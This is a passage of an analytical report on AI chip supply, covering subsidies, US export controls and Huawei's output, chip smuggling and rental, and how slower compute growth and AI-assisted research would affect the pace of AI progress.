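TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, so Taiwan's share will fall only if factories abroad grow faster than its factories there. Even if the share stays the same, the rest of the world will have more capacity to fall back on.

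### Whether subsidies and tariffs buy security

Supporters of subsidies see them as insurance. A chipmaker would bear only part of the losses from a Taiwan crisis, so it will build fewer factories elsewhere than would be best for everyone. Factories abroad also train engineers and attract suppliers, which would make it easier to expand in an emergency. Bloomberg Economics estimates that losing Taiwanese chips would put up to 1.9 million German cars at risk in 2026 but only about 1 million in 2030, because the United States and Europe will be making more advanced chips by then.

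Any rough estimate of what domestic chip factories are worth depends heavily on its assumptions. Bloomberg's war scenario would cost the United States about $2 trillion. If the chance of war is 1% a year and domestic factories would prevent a tenth of the loss, the factories are worth about $2 billion a year, or $40 billion over 20 years. That is roughly equal to the $39 billion the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside for manufacturing subsidies. If the factories prevented only a twentieth of the loss, the subsidies would recover about half their cost.

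Critics can argue that a twentieth is more accurate. Much of the loss would come from the collapse of trade and financial markets, and until 2028 Arizona's AI chips will mostly depend on packaging in Taiwan. Some of the subsidised factories might also have gone ahead without public money, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. According to Wccftech, the orders moved to Arizona in 2025 because TSMC's Taiwanese factories had a backlog.

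Tariffs are harder to defend. A tariff on chips alone would miss most of the chips Americans buy, which arrive inside other products. A tariff on servers would reach them, but it would also make American data centres more expensive. At 25%, it would add about $10,750 to the cost of a $43,000 chip, so a company with a fixed budget could buy a fifth fewer. Until domestic factories and packaging plants are ready to provide an alternative, buyers would pay more for chips from the same Taiwanese plants.

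Subsidies probably add some security, and they add the most when they fund the production step a country lacks. In the United States in 2026, that step is packaging, and another logic factory would add little protection until American plants can package its chips.

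## Export controls and China's own chip supply

American export controls have kept China's output of AI chips far below that of American designers. Huawei, the largest Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese developers have smuggled chips, rented them abroad and imported the weaker ones that the rules allowed. Their best AI models are much closer to the American ones than their chips are.

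### What the controls cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence and can refuse to grant it. Since October 2022 it has restricted AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the restrictions are meant to stop Chinese developers from assembling enough chips to train or run AI models at large scale. TSMC also can't make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers.

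The restriction depends on where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence even if it operates in another country, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. BIS confirmed this in May 2026, but let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had. BIS did not define "bona fide", according to Holland & Knight (2026).

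Controls on HBM, which began in December 2024, are meant to stop Chinese companies from finishing AI chips whose logic dies they can already make. They cover HBM sold by itself, while a finished Nvidia chip that contains HBM comes under the chip rules.

The United States and its allies also restrict exports of chipmaking tools, above all ASML's EUV lithography machines. The restrictions are meant to keep SMIC, China's leading foundry, from making denser chips or making them cheaply in large numbers. In 2023 BIS added more types of tools and extended the licence requirement to 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. SMIC still makes 7nm chips with older machines, but fewer than half of its 7nm dies worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC, according to reports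 cited in Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025).

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that export controls barred it from buying. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The interim final rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get round the chip controls, a practice BIS (2026) calls circumvention through "remote computing arrangements".

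Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule under which an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is only about 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceed it have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is an American company.

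### Reversals over the H20 and H200

| Date | Change in American policy | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for AI chips at or above the A100's level, and for some chipmaking tools | BIS |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips; more tools covered | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM | McGuire |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Morrison Foerster |
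| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, which freezes sales | Blablová and Rahman |
| May 2025 | Government announces it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |
| July 2025 | Nvidia says it will receive licences for the H20 | Blablová and Rahman |
| 8 December 2025 | Government announces that it will approve sales of the H200 | McGuire |
| 15 January 2026 | New rule on H200 licences takes effect | Baker McKenzie |
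| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the rules cover Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | Crowell & Moring |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences for remote access; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule | Morrison Foerster |

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 export limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100 equivalents, before the United States began requiring licences to export them in April 2025. After the United States moved to allow sales again in July, the Chinese government restricted imports of the chip.

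The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power. BIS used to refuse almost all applications to sell such chips to China but now reviews them case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters must show that American buyers have enough supply, have the chips tested in the United States, and guard against unauthorised remote users. The text in the Federal Register also caps shipments of a product to China at half the amount American users receive.

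McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so these chips would provide 3 million H100e, more than three times Huawei's expected output. Actual shipments could be far smaller. In April 2026, Epoch AI still considered the effect of the looser rules on legal shipments uncertain, partly because Chinese policy matters as much as American policy.

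### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is a good proxy for China's ability to make its own AI chips because it has the largest market share among Chinese designers. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's 2026 chips would provide as much compute as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million. Nvidia would therefore make about four times as many chips, each with six to seven times as much compute on average. At the upper end of the study's uncertainty range, Huawei's chips would provide 6% as much total compute as Nvidia's.

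Epoch AI built up the 1.5 million from the memory that Huawei could get.

| Huawei chip | Number in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese company CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM, preserved partly by smuggling in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and its smaller Chinese rival XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

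Half of these chips have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, which needs less memory bandwidth, and keeps its scarce HBM for chips that generate answers. A third of the chips use foreign HBM, and only 16% use Chinese HBM.

The older 910C makes up more than a third of Huawei's compute for the year, a larger share than it makes up of Huawei's chips, because each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e and each 950 as about 0.5. Epoch AI compares the 910C with the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic because the 910C lacks an 8-bit floating-point mode. Many of the 910C's logic dies came from TSMC. In 2024 Huawei got about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo, and Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before the December controls took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled HBM to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese-made and smuggled memory.

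Analysts have underestimated Huawei before. In December 2025, McGuire assumed 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025, a deliberately aggressive figure that was twice the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated the same number. The comparison with Nvidia still holds, since McGuire's aggressive case gives Huawei 4% of Nvidia's compute in 2026, almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

### From a memory limit to a performance limit

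To see what Huawei could sustain, Epoch AI also modelled its output with Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia's advantage is then the product of two ratios:

compute gap = ratio of usable HBM × ratio of compute per gigabyte of HBM

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM, Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 73 | 11 |
| Compute per gigabyte, Nvidia ÷ Huawei | 2.7 | 9 |
| Compute gap | about 200 | about 100 |

Huawei's output on this basis rises to about 1 million H100e in 2028, only 1% of Nvidia's. Memory becomes a less dominant cause of the gap because CXMT is expanding quickly, and chip performance matters more because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. In 2028 the memory ratio is still slightly larger than the performance ratio, so this shift is only about half complete. The gap in total memory bandwidth is smaller and falls from 71 times to 32 times, which makes Huawei more competitive at running models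 than at training them.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's manufacturing can contribute little to this. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin, and its next process is only about 20% denser. Huawei therefore has to use larger dies or put more dies in each package, and both lower the yield. The Ascend 970, due in late 2028, should come close to the peak speed of the Nvidia B200 from late 2024.

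Huawei also links more chips together, with 8,192 in its newest system compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But distant chips share lower-bandwidth connections, so performance depends on how well software keeps the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published measurements that would show how well this works.

The estimate of Chinese HBM supply matters most. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis' figures for CXMT, which show HBM production rising from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI treats these as year-end rates and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished chip. These two choices cut its 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM from almost a million to 240,000. Even the higher number would be only about 2% of Nvidia's compute.

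The model also assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, that SMIC and the packaging companies can keep up, and that the 2028 version of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has 256 gigabytes of HBM. If each chip used more memory, Nvidia could make fewer of them, and the gap would probably shrink. Smuggled HBM is the least certain input, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two Samsung distributors' revenue.

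None of this uncertainty is large enough to bring Huawei's output up to Nvidia's. If Huawei spent more than $40 billion smuggling in ten times as much HBM as Chinese suppliers gave it in 2028, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. Under an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

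### Chinese HBM, lithography and stacked chips

Announcements about Chinese chipmaking often mix products with plans. The table separates them, using Epoch AI's study of Huawei.

| Technology | In production in 2026 | Announced or expected |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | CXMT's first large volumes, probably in 8-layer stacks | Memory between HBM3E and HBM4 in performance by late 2028 |
| Logic | SMIC's N+3 process, a 7nm class | N+4, probably for the Ascend 970 in late 2028 |
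| Advanced lithography machines | None made in China | After 2030 |
| Bonding of stacked dies | Flash memory from the Chinese company YMTC | A bonding machine that Naura unveiled in March 2026; stacked Ascend chips in 2030 |

CXMT already produces HBM in growing volume, though it is about two generations behind the best. China is further from producing its own lithography machines for the finest chip layers. A prototype that printed a fine pattern in a laboratory would not increase chip output until its makers could build copies that expose dozens of wafers an hour and run almost all the time. Until then, SMIC has to print each of the finest layers with several DUV exposures, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

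Huawei hopes to get around this with a method it calls LogicFolding, which splits a logic circuit across two stacked dies and joins them face to face with tiny copper pads. This fits more transistors into the same area and shortens some of the wires between them. Huawei reports 54% higher density for its first folded phone chip, and either 41% lower power or a 13% faster clock. It aims to match the density of a 1.4nm process by 2031.

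AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Suppose that 70% of phone dies of 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only 35% of dies the size of the Ascend 950's (about 400 square millimetres) would work, and both dies in a random pair would work 12% of the time. Huawei can avoid some of this loss by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones. It can also still buy most bonding machines because the export controls don't cover them, but the controls do cover some tools for stacks of three or more layers.

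Nvidia's Feynman chips, due in 2028, are expected to stack dies made on a 1.6nm process, two years before Huawei's first stacked AI chip. Stacking could keep Huawei from falling further behind after 2030, but it gives no lasting advantage over a company that can stack denser dies.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China.

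Epoch AI estimated this range in two ways. The first was to add up the chips that indictments and news reports described as missing or diverted, discount the total for false or exaggerated claims, and scale it up for undetected smuggling. The second was to multiply the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each might sell. The first method gave a median of 530,000 H100e, and the second gave 700,000.

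The biggest uncertainty in estimating how many chips were smuggled into China is the share that investigators detected. If 200,000 H100e of the reported chips reached China, the total would be 400,000 H100e at a detection rate of 50% and 1 million at 20%. Epoch AI allows for rates from 10% to 80%. Two cases account for about 90% of the reported chips. Prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg found that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations.

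Other evidence suggests that the trade is large. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it considered the data unreliable. Epoch AI based part of its dealer estimate on earlier work by CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The mismatch between Chinese and Malaysian trade records is more independent evidence.

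Rented chips never enter China, so the smuggling estimate omits them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates that in 2027 American compute would be 6 times what Chinese companies can use, or 12 times if the United States stopped unlicensed rentals, smuggling and H200 sales. If American compute stayed the same, Chinese companies would lose half of theirs.

Enforcement will determine how much of that loss occurs. The remote-access rule depends on what an exporter knows about a data centre's customers, and Chinese companies can use intermediaries to conceal their identity. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them.

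### The Horinger data centre

Satellite images provide a check on what Huawei has installed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses them to monitor a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for finished buildings, cooling equipment, moving fans and water vapour.

| Date | Estimated compute (H100e) | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 19,000 | 42 MW |
| May 2026 | 41,000 | 87 MW |
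| August 2026 | 81,000 | 170 MW |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 141,000 | 351 MW |

The site's buildings and fans are visible, but Epoch AI had to infer the number of chips from the cooling capacity, company statements and the types of chip available. The site has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2, the world's largest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought about eight times as much compute into China through 2025 as the site has.

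Huawei took 20 months to go from clearing the land at Horinger to running the first building, about as long as developers have needed for some of the largest American sites, so slow construction doesn't seem to be the main reason Horinger is so much smaller. Its chips are also inefficient, needing about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while a data centre full of Nvidia B300s needs about 1.1, including cooling. The site uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and TSMC made many of the dies in those models, so even Horinger may not show what China can do without foreign parts.

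### What scarce compute does to Chinese models

Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by three to four years, but the best Chinese models are much closer to the frontier. Western commentators have described Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, as a frontier-class model. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Moonshot has not said how much text it trained K3 on, so the K3 estimate could be far off.

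Kimi K3 needs so little compute because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. A common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

LongCat 2.0, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time. Training it on 35 trillion tokens works out to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about 3% of what it would take if the model used all its parameters.

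Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham consider this plausible and estimate that the final run took about 33 days. The chips were probably similar to the Ascend 910B, so some may have contained TSMC dies. LongCat shows that Chinese developers can keep a large cluster of these chips working through a long run. DeepSeek had earlier failed to complete a training run on Huawei chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers. However, LongCat performs well below the leading models.

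One Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three to five of Huawei's newest chips when running a model, and eight to ten when training one. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's in 49 days, while 50,000 GB300s could theoretically do it in about five. Experiments and later training would keep 50,000 to 100,000 of the Huawei chips busy for much of a year. That number is between a sixth and a third of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so China could support only a few such projects on these chips.

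Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can also save compute because the developer doesn't have to repeat all the work that produced those answers. But distillation requires access to a stronger model, so it is more useful for catching up than for taking the lead.

A developer with little compute can still reach many users by publishing its model's weights, because users can then run the model on their own chips, though the developer gives up some revenue. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Scarce compute may be one reason, but free weights and low prices would also reduce revenue.

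American developers can use efficient designs too, and apply them to far more chips. The controls therefore seem to limit how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many users they can serve more than their ability to build a good model.

### Whether the controls work

Supporters of tight controls argue that compute is the one input to AI in which the United States has a clear lead. McGuire thinks that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In the supporters' view, selling H200s would give that lead away to fend off Huawei, a competitor that is falling further behind. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the remote-access rule for closing loopholes and protecting America's lead.

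Some supporters of export controls, including Anthropic, also argue that a lead over the next few years could be decisive, because they expect AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors soon. They add that the United States can reasonably slow down for safety only if China does too.

Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang and others expect AI to develop more gradually. They argue that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Wessner (2026) takes a middle position in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, arguing that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership without sustained investment at home.

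Some evidence suggests that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers. Chinese developers are moving more work to Huawei chips, which helps Huawei find and fix problems in its software. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, though the worldwide memory shortage could also explain the deal.

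China wanted its own chips long before the 2022 export controls, and its 2017 AI plan listed hardware as a weakness. In 2025 the government restricted imports of Nvidia's H20 chip, even though China could have bought more. McGuire calls this a negotiating tactic to get better chips. If the aim was instead to favour Chinese suppliers, selling more American chips would not have kept China dependent on them for long.

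The argument that export controls help Huawei is stronger for controls on finished chips than for controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking tools. A ban on Nvidia chips gives Huawei more customers, but Huawei can't make more chips for them in 2026 without more HBM. The extra demand can raise Huawei's profits and encourage investment, but that investment would take years to increase output. Controls on HBM and tools limit output directly, and China would have reason to replace those imports even without the controls.

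The table shows how many times larger American compute would be than the compute available to Chinese companies in two Rhodium Group scenarios. In the first, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies. In the second, it enforces strict controls on chips, smuggling and rentals.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
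|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If the critics are right that Chinese chipmaking grows quickly only because the controls are strict, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under either policy. Strict controls would make the advantage much larger in the years before 2030, but China would enter the 2030s with a far stronger chip industry. The choice of policy therefore depends heavily on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the decade after them.

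## What slower chip growth would do to AI capability

Slower growth in chip supply would slow AI progress, but not necessarily by the same amount. Developers also find methods that get more out of each chip, so the slowdown would depend on whether they could keep finding such methods with less new compute for experiments.

### Effective compute

Analysts combine the two sources of progress in one number:

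effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic progress

If a developer has four times as many chips as a year ago, and new methods let it train an equally good model with a third of the computation, its effective compute has grown twelvefold.

Physical compute at the leading developers has been growing about fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 37. Multiplying the two rates gives 14-fold annual growth in effective compute, so a thousandfold gain takes ln(1000) ÷ ln(14) ≈ 2.6 years.

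The table shows how long it would take if the leading developers' compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of total chip sales, or 1.5-fold a year.

| Scenario | Physical compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent rates | 4× | 3.5× | 2.6 |
| Slower chips, same algorithmic progress | 2.5× | 3.5× | 3.2 |
| Slower chips, algorithms slow in proportion | 2.5× | 2.3× | 4.0 |
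| Much slower chips, same algorithmic progress | 1.5× | 3.5× | 4.2 |
| Much slower chips, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5× | 1.4× | 8.9 |

"In proportion" refers to the number of doublings. Fourfold growth is 2 doublings a year, and 2.5-fold growth is 1.32, which is 66% of that. Algorithmic progress would then also fall to 66% of its usual 1.81 doublings a year, or 2.3-fold growth. Older estimates of fivefold growth in physical compute and threefold in algorithms give similar results. Under those estimates, the wait would rise from 2.6 years to 3.4 if physical growth fell to 2.5-fold, or to 4.5 if algorithms slowed too.

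### Why better algorithms may need more compute

Researchers can't tell from theory alone whether a new training method will work, so they run experiments. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so they have to test the promising ones on models closer to full size. As the best models grow, those tests take more compute. This is a large part of why experiments take up most of developers' R&D compute.

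The record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. OpenAI's R&D compute and the abilities of its models both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025. But its staff also grew, recently by about 1.6 times a year, and the same investors paid for the compute and the staff, so we can't tell from the trend which of the two mattered more.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, are evidence that progress can speed up without a matching surge in chips. Epoch AI found that their capabilities improved two to three times as fast as those of other models on three of the four measures it studied. OpenAI's compute did not grow faster when these models arrived. But developers also began to use far more of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and for longer answers, so the gain did not come from better ideas alone. Chinese developers'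 efficient models are also evidence that a company can do a lot with few chips, though some were trained on the outputs of stronger models.

### A forecast of the delay

Whitfill and colleagues modelled how slower growth in compute would affect AI agents' time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR expected compute limits to slow this growth somewhat, and more work on algorithms to make up part of the loss.

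The model by Whitfill and colleagues has two equations. In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. In the second, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments, λ is how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If E stopped growing, each improvement would make the next one harder, and the percentage growth of A would fall towards zero. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth at λ/β times that rate. Training and experimental compute have grown together, so the model implies that

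growth of time horizon = constant × growth of R&D compute

If compute has half as many doublings a year, so does the time horizon.

This requires the time horizon to rise by a fixed percentage for each 1% of extra effective compute, however large the model already is. To test that, the researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points, or 95% after they adjusted for how much text each model had trained on. The slope was about 0.45, so a thousandfold gain in effective compute makes the time horizon about 23 times as long. However, the gains showed signs of shrinking for the largest models, and the test covered only two families.

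For the forecast, they took OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, under which growth slows from about 2028.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after it begins. If the doubling time rises from 7 months to 14, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one eight doublings away arrives almost five years late. If the gains from compute also shrink at larger scales, the delay for one-week tasks rises from two years to seven.

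The forecast's dates are probably too late, since AI progress has sped up since it was made and the slowdown in compute growth hasn't started. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The forecast's delays are more useful than its dates, but they depend on the assumption that experiments, not labour, limit research. In a variant of the model, labour gets about two-thirds of the weight and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then slows the growth of the time horizon by 45%, only slightly less than the original 50%. But that variant includes only human labour, and AI could increase the supply of research labour far faster than hiring does.

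### Whether AI researchers could do without more chips

Some researchers think that once AI can do AI research, it could keep speeding up its own improvement on a fixed stock of chips. They call this a software-only intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that even with a million brilliant researchers, waiting for experiments to finish would limit progress.

The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to compute, a company uses σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough clever planning can make up for missing experiments. When it is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour can speed up research only to a limit set by the amount of compute. The table shows the effect of adding labour while compute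 stays fixed, assuming for illustration that the two inputs start with equal weight.

| σ | Research output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 35× |

With σ at 0.5, even unlimited labour could never do more than double the output.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One method gave 2.58 and the other gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the paper's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

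The first method treats raw compute as the input to research. Computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies responded by using far more of it per researcher, which suggests that compute can replace labour. The second method instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its best models. These experiments became more expensive even though each operation got cheaper. If computation costs a tenth as much but such an experiment needs a hundred times as much of it, the experiment costs ten times as much. Companies kept paying for them, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

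Neither estimate is solid. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute most companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, which largely explains why the second estimate is near zero. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which would change the result from substitutes to complements.

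The estimates imply different conditions for an explosion. If σ is above 1, progress can accelerate on fixed hardware as long as AI researchers improve faster than ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, it can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

The choice between the methods depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results from a model a thousandth of the full size carry over reliably to the full-size model, researchers can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. AI that got better at designing and interpreting small experiments would therefore make chips less of a limit on research, even if full-size experiments and labour are strong complements today.

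AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experiments, inference and training as separate places where a compute shortage could hold back progress. If the stock of chips is fixed, each additional AI researcher leaves fewer chips for experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by contrast, studies when AI can take over human research work and deliberately leaves out limits on experimental and training compute.

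### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and on interviews with roughly 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

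*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which AI tends to handle better than open-ended work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that analysis is redacted too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

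Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall pace implies a much larger increase in research productivity. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Suppose physical compute and algorithms used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps its old pace, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, with σ at 1, labour has to become 3² = 9 times as productive. Cotra puts the current figure slightly higher, at perhaps 10, because the easiest ideas are already gone. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

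If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, were 0.5, with equal weights on the two, no amount of AI labour could triple the rate of algorithmic progress without more compute for experiments. Either labour can replace experiments more easily than a σ of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also ran many more experiments.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for the second explanation. A company whose researchers have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling progress takes a 7.4-fold increase in labour productivity if experimental compute stays on its old path, but only a threefold increase if compute rises by the same factor. Tadepalli estimates that counting the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration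 to less than half.

This argument doesn't contradict METR's conclusion about training compute, since training runs and experiments are different uses of chips. But it infers what Anthropic did from what it had reason to do, and that can't be confirmed from public figures. Anthropic's total compute spending has grown quickly, but it includes the cost of serving customers. The company has started to publish how it allocates its compute, which could help settle the question (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*).

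METR's finding makes it unlikely that AI labour is nearly useless without more chips. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if chip growth stopped, because Anthropic's compute was growing about fourfold a year throughout.

If AI has already tripled the pace of algorithmic progress, a chip slowdown also delays capability gains less. At that pace, with physical compute growing fourfold a year, a thousandfold gain in effective compute takes about 1.3 years. Slowing physical growth to 2.5-fold a year adds less than two months if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and about eight months if it slows in proportion. At the earlier pace of algorithmic progress, the same slowdown would have added about seven months in the first case and 16 in the second.

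### How one developer can outgrow the supply

A slowdown in chip production doesn't immediately limit a leading developer, because it can take over chips from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from xAI. Epoch AI puts the price at up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equals about a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Such deals can speed up one company without adding to the world's compute, because the chips it gains are no longer available to other users.

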